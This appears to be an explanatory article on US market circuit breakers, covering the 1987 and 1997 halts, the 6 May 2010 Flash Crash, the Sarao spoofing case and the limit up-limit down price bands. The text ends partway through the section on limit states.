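# Trading halts and price limits after the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital failure

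## Electronic share trading and the trading halts in force before 2010

In share trading, a circuit breaker is a rule that stops or restricts trading when prices move by a preset amount. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and regulators reworked them after two failures of automated trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. On 1 August 2012, software at the broker Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the exchanges for 45 minutes. The changes that followed include moving price limits for single shares, lower thresholds for halting the whole market, and compulsory checks inside the firms that send orders. China, South Korea and Thailand have used similar rules. All of these rules deal with systems that act faster than people can, which raises the question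 of whether people can still step in or have only limited the damage in advance.

### How an order book produces a price

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, a list of the orders to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Orders to buy are bids and orders to sell are offers. A very small book might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $20.03 | 500 |
| Offer | $20.02 | 300 |
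| Offer | $20.01 | 200 |
| Bid | $20.00 | 200 |
| Bid | $19.98 | 300 |
| Bid | $19.90 | 200 |
| Bid | $19.50 | 300 |

Every line in the order book is a limit order, which sets the worst price its sender will accept. A trader who wants to buy or sell immediately sends a market order instead, which trades at the best price on the other side. If the highest bid is $20.00, a market order to sell 100 shares trades at $20.00, which becomes the share's latest price.

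Suppose the market order is for 1,000 shares. The exchange's computer fills 200 at $20.00, 300 at $19.98, 200 at $19.90 and the last 300 at $19.50. The seller gets about $19.82 a share on average, but the latest price is $19.50, a fall of 2.5 percent, although nothing about the company has changed. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and this book has little of it. If buyers had bid for 5,000 shares at $20.00, the same order would have left the price where it was. If the buyers who placed the two best bids had cancelled them first, a sale of only 500 shares would have lowered the price to $19.50.

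The seller could have used a limit order at $19.95. Half the shares would then have sold at $20.00 and $19.98, and the other 500 would have stayed in the book as an offer at $19.95, perhaps never to trade. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, explained this trade-off to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. A market order is generally sure to trade, but at any price. A limit order protects the price but may go unfilled if the market moves away. She added that a large market order in a thinly traded security can break through many price levels before it is filled.

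### Who trades, and where

Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell the same share and earn the difference between the two prices. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a specialist did this work and had a duty to provide liquidity whether the market was rising or falling, and not to trade in ways that would destabilise it. By 2010 high-frequency traders had largely taken over the role without taking on the duties. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means firms that trade their own money by computer at very high speed, cancel most of their orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day holding almost nothing. A single firm could make more than a million trades in a day, and Schapiro noted that such firms were often estimated to account for half or more of US share volume. She also said that these firms compete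 on speed, but every check and filter in their code slows it down.

Two other products link the prices of individual shares. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of securities, and its shares trade all day like any company's. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large US companies. Traders can change their holdings faster and more cheaply with futures than by trading hundreds of separate shares, so futures tend to react to news first, according to *Circuit Breakers* (1998), a newsletter article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. When the future drops below the level that share prices imply, arbitrage traders close the gap by selling the shares, and the fall passes from the futures market in Chicago to the share market in New York.

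Each share also has more than one order book. In September 2009, according to the SEC's consultation paper *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), no exchange handled more than 19.4 percent of US share volume. All registered exchanges together handled 63.8 percent, and electronic networks that also displayed their best prices handled another 10.8 percent. The remaining quarter traded out of public view. Around 32 "dark pools", private venues that do not publish their orders, had 7.9 percent, and more than 200 brokers matched the other 17.5 percent internally. A 2005 regulation links the displayed markets by forbidding a venue to execute a trade at a worse price than one immediately available elsewhere, so a large sell order can exhaust the bids at several exchanges within moments.

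### From the trading floor to the machine

That regulation also sped up the move away from human trading. An earlier rule had protected quotations from the trading floor, even though a response could take 10 to 20 seconds. The new rule protected only quotations that a computer could access immediately, and the exchanges built systems that met this requirement. NYSE opened its displayed quotations to fully automated trading in October 2006. Between January 2005 and October 2009, the average time NYSE took to execute a small market order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, and its share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79.1 percent to 25.1 percent. Daily trades in those companies across all venues rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in the first ten months of 2009, and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. People still chose the strategies and wrote the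 programs, but by then programs set most of the individual bids and offers.

By early 2010, some exchanges were responding to orders in less than a millisecond. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that a king is in check, according to Quartz's *What if someone told you the stock market crashed and spiked*. In that time, a program running beside the exchange's machines could send an order, receive the response and react to it several hundred times. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) examined millisecond-scale market data and found an abrupt transition to an all-machine phase of trading, in which people lose the ability to intervene in real time. Quartz reported 18,000 tiny crashes and spikes since 2006.

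Their result concerns events shorter than a second and should not be extended to every market failure. A fall in the whole market takes minutes or hours, so people can see it happening, but they usually lack time to find out why. Schapiro thought that programs were particularly weak at such moments. Programmers base them on past trading conditions and may instruct them to shut down when events stop resembling those conditions, so the liquidity they supply can vanish just when sellers need it. People, she argued, have "the capacity, flexibility, and creativity to assess and respond to highly unusual events". On that view, a pause in trading gives people, who are slower but more adaptable than programs, time to respond.

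### The crash of 1987 and the first market-wide halts

The first halts were a response to a crash in a largely manual market. On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23 percent. It had lost 6 percent and then 9 percent in the previous two weeks. The NYSE had no circuit breaker, and the futures exchange in Chicago had dropped its daily price limit in 1983.

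Later studies focused on the following day, 20 October. By midday, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that trading in one share after another had stopped without any plan. The NYSE was officially open, but at one point more than 20 percent of the shares underlying the index contracts were not trading, and the main options and futures exchanges in Chicago suspended their own contracts. Payments between banks ran late, and rumours spread that some clearinghouses, the institutions that guarantee and settle trades, had failed. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded in January 1988 that a market under such strain will stop anyway, and that officials should plan the stop rather than wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

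In May 1988 a working group of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators proposed specific thresholds for trading halts, and the exchanges put them into force in October. A fall in the Dow of 250 points from the previous day's close, then about 12 percent, would stop trading in shares, options and index futures for one hour. A fall of 400 points, then about 19 percent, would stop it for two hours. The NYSE also adopted the "sidecar", which held back computer-sent orders for baskets of shares for five minutes while other orders went through.

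The working group wanted halts to be rare and to cover every linked market at once. A halt stops people from cutting their risks and stops prices from absorbing news, so it is justified only in an emergency. If one market closes while a linked one stays open, sellers move to the open one.

The weakness of the triggers was that they were set in points rather than percentages. The working group had expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12 and 20 percent, but share prices rose for years and the triggers stayed the same. By July 1996 a 250-point fall was a decline of 4.5 percent, and a 400-point fall was a decline of 7 percent. That month the regulators approved cutting the halts to half their original length, and early in 1997 they let the exchanges raise the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which were still well below the original levels in percentage terms.

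### The halt of 27 October 1997

The rules first halted trading nine months later, on Monday 27 October 1997, when US shares fell after steep declines in Asian markets. According to the SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger at 1:59 p.m., recovered about 70 points, then fell again and reached the trigger at 2:36. Trading resumed at 3:06 after a 30-minute halt. Twenty-four minutes later the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a second halt. This halt was meant to last an hour, but only half an hour of the normal session remained, so the market closed for the day, down 7.18 percent. On Tuesday prices fell a further 2.6 percent by 10:06 a.m., then rallied to finish up 4.7 percent.

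SEC staff interviewed the most active brokers and fund companies, and none thought the first halt was necessary. The market was down 4.54 percent when the halt began, a level it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading was orderly, and most firms' staff waited out the half hour. Several firms that used computer models to trade baskets of shares reported that the approaching threshold made no difference to their selling. They had not written the possibility of a halt into the models and could not add it quickly enough that afternoon.

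The second halt raised concerns about a magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a threshold because traders hurry to act before the market reaches it. Virtually all the firms believed this had happened after 3:06, when everyone knew that a fall of another 200 points would end the day's trading. The figures partly support that belief. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning, 0.03 percent a minute from 1:03 to 2:35 p.m., and 0.10 percent a minute after the reopening. The average gap between bids and offers was also 47 percent wider than it had been four days earlier. But the decline did not steadily accelerate toward the trigger, as one would expect with a magnet effect, and the market was already volatile. Staff concluded that one afternoon could not settle the matter, which seems right, because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without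 the threshold.

In testimony in January 1998, the SEC said that "markets operate best when they are open" and that the October 1997 fall was not the kind of extraordinary decline the halts were meant for. The early close that day also kept firms from closing out positions in options and other contracts, and one firm lost more than $1 million as a result. On a day when many contracts expired, the losses could have been severe. Mutual funds also need closing prices to work out what they owe to investors who withdraw money.

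### The thresholds in force in 2010

New rules took effect on 15 April 1998. They replaced fixed points with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and they made the length of a halt depend on the time of day. The same thresholds still applied in May 2010:

| Fall in the Dow from the previous close | Time reached | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Before 2:00 p.m. | One-hour halt |
| | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | 30-minute halt |
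| | 2:30 p.m. or later | No halt |
| 20 percent | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two-hour halt |
| | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | One-hour halt |
| | 2:00 p.m. or later | Market closes for the day |
| 30 percent | Any time | Market closes for the day |

The late-afternoon rule was a direct response to the events of 1997. With a 4:00 p.m. close, a long halt that began after 2:30 would have left little or no time for the market to reopen and close normally. The drawback was that in the last 90 minutes of every trading day, only a fall of at least 20 percent could stop the market, and that would end the session.

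The percentages were also approximate. At the start of each quarter, NYSE fixed the triggers for the next three months at 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow's average close over the previous month, rounded to the nearest 50 points. The first trigger was 1,000 points in the third quarter of 2010, according to Hedgeweek's *NYSE implement new circuit breaker levels* (2010), and 1,150 points in the first quarter of 2011, according to NYSE's *New Rule 80B Circuit Breaker Levels for First Quarter 2011* (2010). If the Dow rose from 10,000 to 11,000 within a quarter, a 1,000-point trigger would equal a fall of about 9 percent.

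When the SEC approved these levels in 1998 to replace triggers of 350 and 550 points, they stood at roughly 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. No market decline ever triggered them. The next market-wide halts after 1997 came in March 2020, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), under the lower thresholds that the SEC approved in 2012.

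The rules for halting individual shares were less comprehensive. All venues stopped trading a share when its main exchange announced that important company news was coming, which happened almost daily, but no common rule stopped trading because of a sharp price move alone. NYSE had its own mechanism, the liquidity replenishment point. When a share's price moved by roughly 1 to 3 percent within 30 seconds, NYSE switched the share from automatic trading to a manual auction, and a market maker on the floor looked for more buyers or sellers. Other exchanges could keep trading the share during the auction, even at prices worse than NYSE's.

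### Cancelled trades, human override and automatic limits

Exchanges could also cancel a completed trade if its price was clearly wrong. Before the 2010 reforms, exchange officials chose the cut-off case by case, so traders could not know in advance how far from the normal price a trade had to be to be cancelled. Cancelling protects someone whose market order sold at an absurd price, but it also takes the gain from whoever was willing to buy while everyone else was selling. Schapiro counted this among its drawbacks, since a falling market needs such buyers.

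These devices include human overrides and automatic limits. A human override lets a person stop, reverse or change an automated system while it is running or afterwards, as when a driver brakes to take over from cruise control. An automatic limit is a boundary set in advance that takes effect without anyone deciding at that moment, as when a household fuse cuts the current because a circuit draws too much.

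## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling before the crash on Thursday 6 May 2010, as investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. At 2:47 it was 998.5 points below the previous day's close, a fall of about 9.2 percent. It had recovered most of the sudden drop by shortly after 3:00 and closed 3.2 percent down.

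The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint study by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The staffs took almost five months to explain events that lasted about half an hour, partly because firms and exchanges recorded their data in different formats. *Findings* describes two separate losses of liquidity, first in index futures and then in individual shares.

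### The selling program

The first took place in the E-mini S&P 500, an index future that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). It is the most heavily traded US share-index product by dollar value. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. Outstanding buy orders had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

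At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall, since a seller of futures gains when the index drops. The staffs did not name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed Financial.

The company could have asked a broker to find buyers for the whole block, or had a trader enter the orders by hand. Instead it used a program that aimed only to keep its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes. In a sale of similar size within the previous year, the company's traders had entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took price and time into account as well as volume. Selling the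 first 75,000 contracts on that occasion took more than five hours.

A volume target, under which a seller takes a fixed share of trading, should usually keep the seller from moving the price much, because heavy trading tends to mean that many people are willing to buy. But volume can also be high when few people want to keep the contract, because the same contract can trade many times before it reaches someone who does.

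Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and fast traders resell each contract from the program five times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. Each contract the program sells then adds six to the volume, and the program counts all six when it sets its next sale.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9 percent | Volume in this minute |
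|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 30,800 |
| 2 | 30,800 | 2,772 | 36,632 |
| 3 | 36,632 | 3,297 | 39,782 |
| 4 | 39,782 | 3,580 | 41,480 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling twice as fast as in the first, although no new buyers have arrived. In this example its sales level off at about 3,900 contracts a minute, because each contract sold causes it to sell only 0.54 more a minute later. If every contract changed hands 12 times, each contract sold would cause it to sell 1.08 more, and its sales would keep speeding up until it ran out of contracts or something else stopped it.

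The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, other short-term traders and arbitrage traders. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Such firms try to keep their holdings near zero, so they sold about 2,000 of those contracts from 2:41 through 2:44 p.m. Arbitrage traders bought futures and sold the matching shares or exchange-traded funds, which carried the fall into the share market. In those four minutes, the E-mini and SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, each lost about 3 percent.

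Too few buyers meant to keep what they bought. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who were building up lasting short positions or cutting their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 from the program. Traders on the other side bought about 50,000. The remaining 30,000 were more than the short-term traders could hold. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net.

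In the last seconds of the fall, high-frequency traders were mainly trading with one another. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. A program that measured only volume would have registered heavy trading, yet by 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the book, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds.

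### Five seconds without trading in Chicago

At 2:45:28, CME's automatic Stop Logic safeguard suspended trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic is designed to prevent chain reactions among stop-loss orders, which tell a broker or an exchange to sell if the price falls to a stated level. Many of these orders become market orders at that level. Each sale can push the price down to the next stop-loss level and set off another sale.

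Stop Logic therefore calculates, when a trade is about to set off stop-loss orders, how far the price would move if it filled them from the other orders then in the book. CME allowed the E-mini a range of six index points in either direction, a little under 0.6 percent at that afternoon's prices. If the last trade was at 1,060 and the stop-loss orders would have driven the price to 1,052, Stop Logic would suspend trading before filling them. A large but gradual fall, with enough buyers at each price, would not trigger it.

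During the suspension, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could trade. CME's computer then set a new price by the same auction it used to open trading each day, and normal trading resumed at 2:45:33. By then some of the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had placed orders. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed. The selling program continued to sell its remaining 40,000 or so contracts as prices recovered, until about 2:51.

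The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The timing supports this, since the accelerating fall ended at the pause. But this is only one case, and the E-mini had already lost more than 5 percent in 13 minutes, so the low price might have brought in buyers without a pause. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records, though, that Stop Logic had paused E-mini trading several times in similar conditions during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

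CME's trading halt at 2:45:28 was automatic. Staff had set the six-point range and the five-second length in advance. Five seconds was too short for anyone to find out why prices were falling. Some people probably looked at the price and entered orders in that time, but programs and orders already prepared must have supplied much of the new buying.

### Shares at one cent and at $100,000

Stop Logic covered only futures, so shares kept trading through the five-second pause. Many continued to fall after the E-mini had begun to recover, because the firms that normally bid for them had stopped doing so.

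Many of these firms had built their own limits into their trading systems, which stopped trading when prices moved too far. At about 2:45, after the sudden fall in the index, those limits took effect at many firms at once. The pauses were meant to let traders and risk managers look at the market before automated trading resumed. Of that afternoon's events, they came closest to the idea that a halt gives people time to use their judgment.

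When people looked, they found several reasons to stay out. Firms told the staffs that the prices might have come from bad data. Some were near their limits on losses or holdings. Others feared that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with half of a position, and some suspected a catastrophe that had not yet reached the news. Some firms then offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. A few went back to trading by hand, but with volume up almost tenfold, their traders could follow only a few shares. These decisions were reasonable for each firm, but together they left many shares with hardly any buyers.

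Many brokers that usually matched small investors' orders internally added to the shortage by starting to send those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining bids. Some were stop-loss orders, which customers had placed to limit their losses. In a normal market such an order might execute a few cents below its stop price, but that afternoon it executed at the next available bid, however low.

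In some shares the next bid was a stub quote, a placeholder that no one expected to trade. Exchanges required market makers to keep both a bid and an offer in the book at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty with a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000, and some exchanges entered such quotes for it. Once every genuine bid had gone, a market order to sell went to the one-cent bid, the best price left in the book. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had traded at around $40 earlier that afternoon, sold for a cent. Some market orders to buy reached stub offers in the same way, and some shares in the auction house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000 each.

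About 86 percent of securities had lows that day less than 10 percent away from their 2:40 price, roughly in line with the fall in the index, and the other 14 percent fell further. Exchange-traded funds did worst, accounting for about 70 percent of the securities whose trades the exchanges later cancelled for being at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. Madhavan (2012), as summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that the funds that traded at placeholder prices tended to be those whose trading was spread over many venues.

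Differences between the exchanges may have worsened the crash, though the evidence is mixed. According to CFTC and SEC staff, some market participants said NYSE's slow auctions for fast-moving shares sent sell orders to exchanges with few bids. Others said the auctions gathered buyers who absorbed part of the selling. A few minutes before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, NYSE's sister exchange. The rules let them do so when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Almost all exchange-traded funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, so its bids were especially important to them.

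### Why the market-wide halt did not apply

The market-wide halt did not take effect that afternoon. The first trigger was nominally a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which NYSE's rounding had set at 1,050 points for the second quarter of 2010. At its low, the Dow was down 998.5 points, about 50 short of the trigger.

The first trigger for a market-wide trading halt stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., and the Dow reached its low at 2:47, so a further fall of 50 points would not have halted trading. At 2:30 the Dow was down only about 2.5 percent. The next trigger, at 20 percent, required a fall of about 2,150 points.

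Even if the halt had still applied late in the afternoon, it would have done little for a share like Accenture. It depended on an index of 30 large companies, and the worst prices came in single shares while that index was already rising. Within weeks the exchanges were preparing pauses for individual shares.

### The trades cancelled that evening

By about 3:00, firms had checked their data and returned to the market, and most shares were trading near their earlier prices. After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from the share's price at 2:40. The decision covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders.

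Officials reversed some of the automated trades hours after they took place, and the rule they used was crude. For a share that stood at $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who had sold at $16.10 lost almost 60 percent and had no remedy.

The cut-off could hurt professional buyers too. A trader might have bought that share at $15, during the worst of the fall, and sold it at $30 a few minutes later. The exchanges would cancel the purchase and let the sale stand. The trader would owe a share sold at $30 and have to buy another at about $40. Firms had worried about this at 2:45, which gave them a reason to stay away when the market most needed bids.

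CFTC and SEC staff heard many complaints about the 60 percent figure. Firms objected that the exchanges had chosen it after the event, by a process outsiders could not follow. The staff accepted that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to supply liquidity.

### The dispute over the selling program

The first theories included a typing error and sabotage. After 12 days, CFTC and SEC staff reported that they had found no evidence of "fat finger" errors, computer hacking or terrorism, although they could not fully exclude them. In their final report, they described the crash as starting with the large sale, when the market was already short of buyers. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) took the report to show that "there was no one culprit", and listed the sale, bad news from Europe, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets among the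 things that had gone wrong.

CME rejected the emphasis on the sale. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and that the company had entered them in small pieces, for an ordinary purpose, without revealing the total. The company sold more than half of them while the price was rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, it accounted for less than 5 percent of sales.

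The staffs' own figures support some of this. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the volume, so total volume was around 420,000. Nine percent of that is about 38,000, more than the program sold in the whole period from 2:32 to 2:45. The program must have fallen well behind its target during the steepest part of the decline, so the feedback in the worked example was weaker in practice than the 9 percent rule alone implies.

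The program may still have contributed to the crash, however. The harm a sale does depends on how many lasting buyers there are, and the program's 35,000 contracts exceeded the 30,000-contract gap between lasting sellers and lasting buyers. Four days after the crash, CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) treated high volume as a sign of liquidity, reporting that E-mini volume was close to eight times that of SPY at the worst moment, after adjusting for product size. But much of the trading just before the pause consisted of fast traders passing contracts to one another, so high volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy.

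Nanex, a market data company, made a more specific objection, arguing that the seller never sent orders that could trade immediately. On that view, the program waited for buyers while other sellers used up the bids. Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) examined the seller's trading and found that half its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. If so, the program did take bids from the order book, though less often than a seller using only market orders. They also argued that the usual link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. Arbitrage traders would then have stopped moving the selling pressure into shares, and the E-mini would have had to fall further to attract buyers.

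### High-frequency traders and order-flow toxicity

The staffs relied partly on an early version of the work by Kirilenko and colleagues on how fast traders behaved. The researchers sorted trading accounts by their activity on the three days before 6 May. They classed accounts that bought and sold without building up large positions as intermediaries, and the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. Each account kept its label on 6 May even if it behaved differently that day, so the method could detect changes in behaviour.

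The researchers compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. High-frequency traders followed the same pattern on 6 May as on the days before. They generally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they often took the last few contracts on offer at a price just before it moved. Slower intermediaries usually did the opposite, buying as the price fell, but their pattern changed during the crash.

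In an earlier draft, from 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues stated more directly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of everyone else. When a fast trader takes the last bids at one price, a slower seller has to accept the next price down. On a quiet day this costs the slower trader very little, but on 6 May it sped up a fall already under way. No one had a duty to keep bidding in the E-mini, so the finding does not show how market makers with such a duty would have behaved. The data also covered only completed trades, not orders that traders had placed and then cancelled.

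Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for the cause earlier in the day, in what they call order-flow toxicity, the risk to a market maker that the people trading with it know something it does not. A market maker that keeps buying from better-informed sellers loses money as the price falls, and if the losses grow large enough it stops bidding.

"The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'" (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) measured the imbalance between buying and selling before the crash. It divided the day's trading into blocks of equal volume rather than equal time, then estimated how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers. The imbalance is the difference as a share of the block's volume. If sellers were behind 35,000 of the 50,000 contracts in a block and buyers behind the other 15,000, the difference is 20,000, or 40 percent. The average imbalance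 over the latest 50 blocks was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. The paper concluded that market makers had been losing money to one-sided selling for some time, so the market was already fragile when the large sale began. If that is right, regulators could have had a warning.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disputed this. They calculated that the measure peaked after the crash and seemed predictive mainly because it rises mechanically with trading volume. Even without the measure, the staffs' figures on waiting orders show that bids had been disappearing since the morning. It is much less certain that anyone could have recognised the danger at noon.

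### The case against Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, whom US authorities suspected of contributing to it. Sarao traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors charged him with fraud, manipulation and spoofing, and the CFTC brought a civil case. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they trade, so that other traders see more buying or selling interest than exists.

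According to the authorities, Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. Other traders, and programs that read the order book, would see many sell orders and lower their prices. Sarao could sell at the higher price and buy back at the lower one. The authorities said he ran the program for more than two hours on 6 May, with orders worth about $170 million to $200 million, at times more than 20 percent of all visible sell orders. The program changed the orders more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them, and prosecutors put his profit that day at about $879,000.

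The CFTC alleged that Sarao's orders had contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, which was one of the conditions that led to the crash. The authorities did not claim that he had caused it by himself. The allegation fits the findings about the large sale, since false sell orders could have driven away some of the buyers the selling program needed. It also explains how researchers who used only completed trades could have missed him.

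The timing suggests that Navinder Sarao did not play a large part in the crash. According to prosecutors, he switched his trading program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall. He also used similar methods on many other days without a comparable crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) studied the E-mini order book in detail and concluded that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash, and that market conditions and the large sale were enough to explain it.

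Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to give up about $12.9 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison, followed by a year of home confinement. Because he pleaded guilty, no court tested the claim that his orders had helped cause the crash.

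## From single-share pauses to price bands, 2010 to 2013

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved the first of the new measures, a trading pause for single shares. If a share's price moved too far within five minutes (10 percent for the first shares covered), every US venue stopped trading it for five minutes. The share's main exchange then reopened trading with an auction.

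The exchanges and FINRA had proposed the pause as a pilot, a temporary rule they could study before making it permanent. It first applied to companies in the S&P 500. In September 2010 the SEC let the exchanges add the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, and some exchange-traded funds. In June 2011 it let them add all other listed shares. Because the pause depended on a share's own price, it could have stopped trading in Accenture on 6 May while the index was recovering.

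The pilot's weakness was that a single completed trade could trigger a pause. Suppose a share trades at $40 and someone sends a market order to sell when the only bid left is $35. The order trades at $35, 12.5 percent lower, and the pause begins. Nothing has happened to the company, but nobody can trade its shares for five minutes, and the seller has already received the bad price. The SEC acknowledged in its order of 31 May 2012 that erroneous trades had triggered halts throughout the pilot (Federal Register, 2012).

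### Placeholder quotes and cancelled trades

The SEC approved two other changes in 2010. In September it approved clearer standards for cancelling trades, which left exchange officials less discretion. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, a guide from a company that runs four US share exchanges, gives guidelines that depend on the share's price:

| Share price | Distance at which a trade counts as clearly wrong |
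|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10 percent |
| $25 to $50 | 5 percent |
| Above $50 | 3 percent |

For a $40 share, the 5 percent guideline puts the lower cut-off at $38. On the evening of 6 May, officials chose a cut-off equivalent to $16 for such a share. Under the guidelines, a trader who buys at $38.50 during a sharp fall can expect to keep the shares, and so has less reason to stay out of the market.

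In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes, the placeholder bids and offers at which some of the worst trades of 6 May took place. Market makers now had to keep their bids and offers within a set percentage of the best prices in the market. If that percentage were 8 and the best bid were $40, a market maker could bid no lower than $36.80. The rule eliminated one-cent placeholder bids, but it did not set a fixed minimum price, because the lowest permitted bid falls with the best bid.

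### How the plan calculates a price band

On 5 April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA asked the SEC to approve the limit up-limit down plan (LULD) as a replacement for the single-share pause pilot. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012, along with new thresholds for market-wide halts. LULD forbids trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in a share only if its price stays at the edge of the band.

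A data service called the securities information processor calculates the band. It already collected trades and quotes from every venue and published them as one stream. Under LULD, it also works out a reference price for each share, which is the simple average price of the trades in the previous five minutes. If R is the reference price and p is the permitted percentage, then:

- Lower band = R × (1 − p)
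- Upper band = R × (1 + p)

With a reference price of $100 and a permitted move of 5 percent, the share can trade between $95 and $105. The processor recalculates the average continuously, but it publishes a new reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 percent. Each new reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades for five minutes, the existing reference price remains.

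The band follows the price down. Suppose trades in the $100 share arrive at a steady rate and the price suddenly drops to just above $95. After about a minute, a fifth of the trades in the average are at the lower price, which lowers the average to about $99, and the processor publishes a lower band of $94.05. A share can therefore fall a long way under LULD without leaving its band if it falls slowly enough.

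The size of the band depends on a share's tier and its closing price on the previous day. Tier 1 covers the shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 covers all other shares and funds.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less |

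At a reference price of 50 cents, the 15-cent limit applies, which allows a move of 30 percent. At 10 cents, the 75 percent limit applies, which allows a move of 7.5 cents. The bands are wider for low-priced shares because a few cents make a large percentage difference. They are also wider for leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily moves. A tier 2 fund that aims to triple those moves gets three times the usual percentage, or 30 percent instead of 10.

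Some trades can still take place outside the band. According to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, they must be exempt from the rule against trading at a worse price than one available elsewhere, and they must not update the share's latest published price. The limits also do not apply to the opening, reopening and closing auctions on a share's main exchange.

### Limit states, straddle states and pauses

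Suppose sellers have used up every bid at or above a lower band of $95, and the next bid is $94.60. No exchange may fill a sell order at $94.60. If a seller has sent a limit order at $90, Cboe by default displays the unsold part at $95, the lowest price allowed. The seller can choose to have Cboe reject that part instead.

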